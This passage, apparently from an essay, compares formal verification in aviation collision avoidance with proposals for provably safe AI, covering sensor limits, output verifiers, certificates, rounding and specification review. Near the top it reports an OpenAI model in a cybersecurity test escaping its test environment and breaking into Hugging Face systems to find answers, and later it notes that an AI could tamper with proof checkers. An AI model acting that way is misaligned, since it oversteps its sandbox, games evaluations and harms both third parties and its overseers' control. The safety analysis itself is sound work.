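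An AI system may also search for mistakes in the model behind a safety proof, and may do so very effectively if that helps it complete a task. An intruder aircraft doesn't search for them. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in the software around the test, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers. The testers had assumed that the test environment was isolated. A safety proof that relied on the same assumption would not have applied to what the model did.

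Sensors are a problem in both fields. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as an open challenge and suggest comparing readings from several sensors. The comparison works only if the sensors fail independently. The altimeters in the helicopter that crashed over the Potomac probably all read about 100 ft too low, so comparing them might not have revealed the error.

The best answer to the model gap is to restrict where the system operates and monitor whether the restrictions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars, with a full specification for situations the model covers and a smaller core specification, with a backup system, for everything else. They would also let some AI systems run only for a fixed period before developers had to verify them again. A shorter period leaves less of the future to model, but the system can still do something irreversible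 before the period ends.

### The controller, its arithmetic and the verifier

Provable-safety proposals have an advantage over most of the aviation work because they involve designing the system from the start so that its safety can be proved. Most aviation researchers had to verify tables and networks that already existed, and even networks of 300 neurons were hard to verify.

Exact methods cannot realistically be applied to the largest AI models. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons and recommend statistical estimates instead. On the ACAS Xu networks, their preferred method came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. But the method assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. It also assumes that disturbances are random, so it does not cover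 an opponent who looks for the worst case. Random testing can also miss whole kinds of failure, as happened with 150 million simulated ACAS Xu encounters.

In the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier can check each of a network's outputs before it takes effect, so no proof about the network itself is required. Another method is to search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that guarantees the desired property if it passes a simple check. To show that a system settles down, for example, the certificate can be a quantity that falls at every step until the system is at rest. Under Ammann's programme, AI would do the difficult search for certificates, and a small, trusted program would check them. The ACAS X safe regions serve a similar purpose in collision avoidance, although researchers derived them by hand.

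The controller that Kouskoulas and colleagues generated directly from a proof is one good test of designing for proof in aviation. This method closed the gap between the proof and the controller, but the proof's model could still differ from the real world. When the tracking data were noisier than the proof assumed, the controller no longer prevented every NMAC.

Checking outputs also requires something safe to do after rejecting one. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

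Rounding is a bigger problem for large AI models than for avionics if the proof is about the network, because the same model may run on many kinds of hardware, which can round differently. If a small conventional program checks the network's outputs, the proof only has to account for rounding in that program. NASA's verified ADS-B software shows that this can be done for a short program.

Errors in the verifier have a similar solution, since a small program can check a proof even if the tool that found it has bugs. A capable AI system might also tamper with the checker or the computer that runs it, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware as well as proofs. Ammann adds that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

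### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI might soon overtake people at proving theorems. A system from Meta had already proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems without human help in 2022. Ammann cites later work in which AI wrote formal proofs at mathematical olympiad level, and the UK programme is now building tools for fleets of AI agents to produce verified software. Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification much before it was too late. Dickson now looks too pessimistic about finding proofs, but may still be right about modelling the world.

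A mathematical theorem can be extremely hard to prove, but its statement is exact and does not depend on a sensor or a pilot. AI-written proofs of such theorems therefore show that the evaluation gap is becoming much easier to close, but they are not evidence about the requirement gap.

Making proofs easier to produce can narrow part of the model gap. No published ACAS X theorem covers a slow pilot and a manoeuvring intruder together, but AI could make such a theorem practical to prove. It could also repeat the proof after every change to the software, so that the theorem covers the current version. But no proof can establish how hard a startled pilot will push on the controls, which has to be measured.

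The requirement gap could become more dangerous if AI agents produce thousands of proofs a day. Attempting a proof by hand forces people to spend a long time studying the requirements, and they may read them less carefully when AI agents write the proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people write and review them.

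AI can also help with that work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For TCAS II, such a tool could have compared "prevent every NMAC" with "give no advisories near the ground" and generated a test case like the encounter over the Potomac. People would still have had to decide how many unwanted alerts to accept to prevent it.

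Some critics of the claim that AI can be proved safe still welcome verified software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write it, but does not regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety. The aviation record supports this view. Verified software removes one important source of failure, but the aircraft over Überlingen and the Potomac collided for other reasons.

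### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Tegmark and Omohundro include "a plane refusing to fly into buildings" among their examples of hardware that provably meets a specification. This requirement needs starting conditions. At 250 knots and 30 degrees of bank, an aircraft takes about ten seconds to move 1,000 ft sideways, and it travels about 4,300 ft forward in that time. It also needs time to roll into the turn. If the system takes over later than that, the aircraft may hit the building whatever the software does.

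The rule also conflicts with landing, because airports have terminals and hangars near their runways. The designers would have to exempt landings, and the proof would then not cover them, just as TCAS II gives no advisories close to the ground.

A responsible claim would state what the system prevents, under which conditions, and for which version of the product. It would identify what checked the proof, give the evidence for the assumptions, and explain what happens when they fail. Levy and Perl would also have a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the operating conditions in advance, so that these are not left to the developer. With invented figures, the claim about the plane might become:

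> Version 3.1 of the guidance software keeps the aircraft at least 500 ft from every building in release 12 of the obstacle database, except during take-off and landing. This holds if the software takes control at least two nautical miles from the building, the airspeed is below 250 knots, the wind is below 60 knots, the position error is below 100 ft, and the aircraft responds as the published flight model describes. An independent proof checker has confirmed this for the compiled program on the installed processor, including rounding. In 40,000 hours of test flights, there were four occasions when at least one of these conditions failed. When the monitor detects such a failure, the aircraft climbs, but the proof does not cover the climb.

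On these figures, the proof stops applying about once in 10,000 flight hours. Crashes would be rarer, since most of these failures would happen far from any building. The designers would probably improve safety more with a better position sensor, or a proof about the climb, than with another theorem about the guidance software. They would also have to keep the database up to date, because the theorem would still be true if the aircraft flew into a tower built after release 12.
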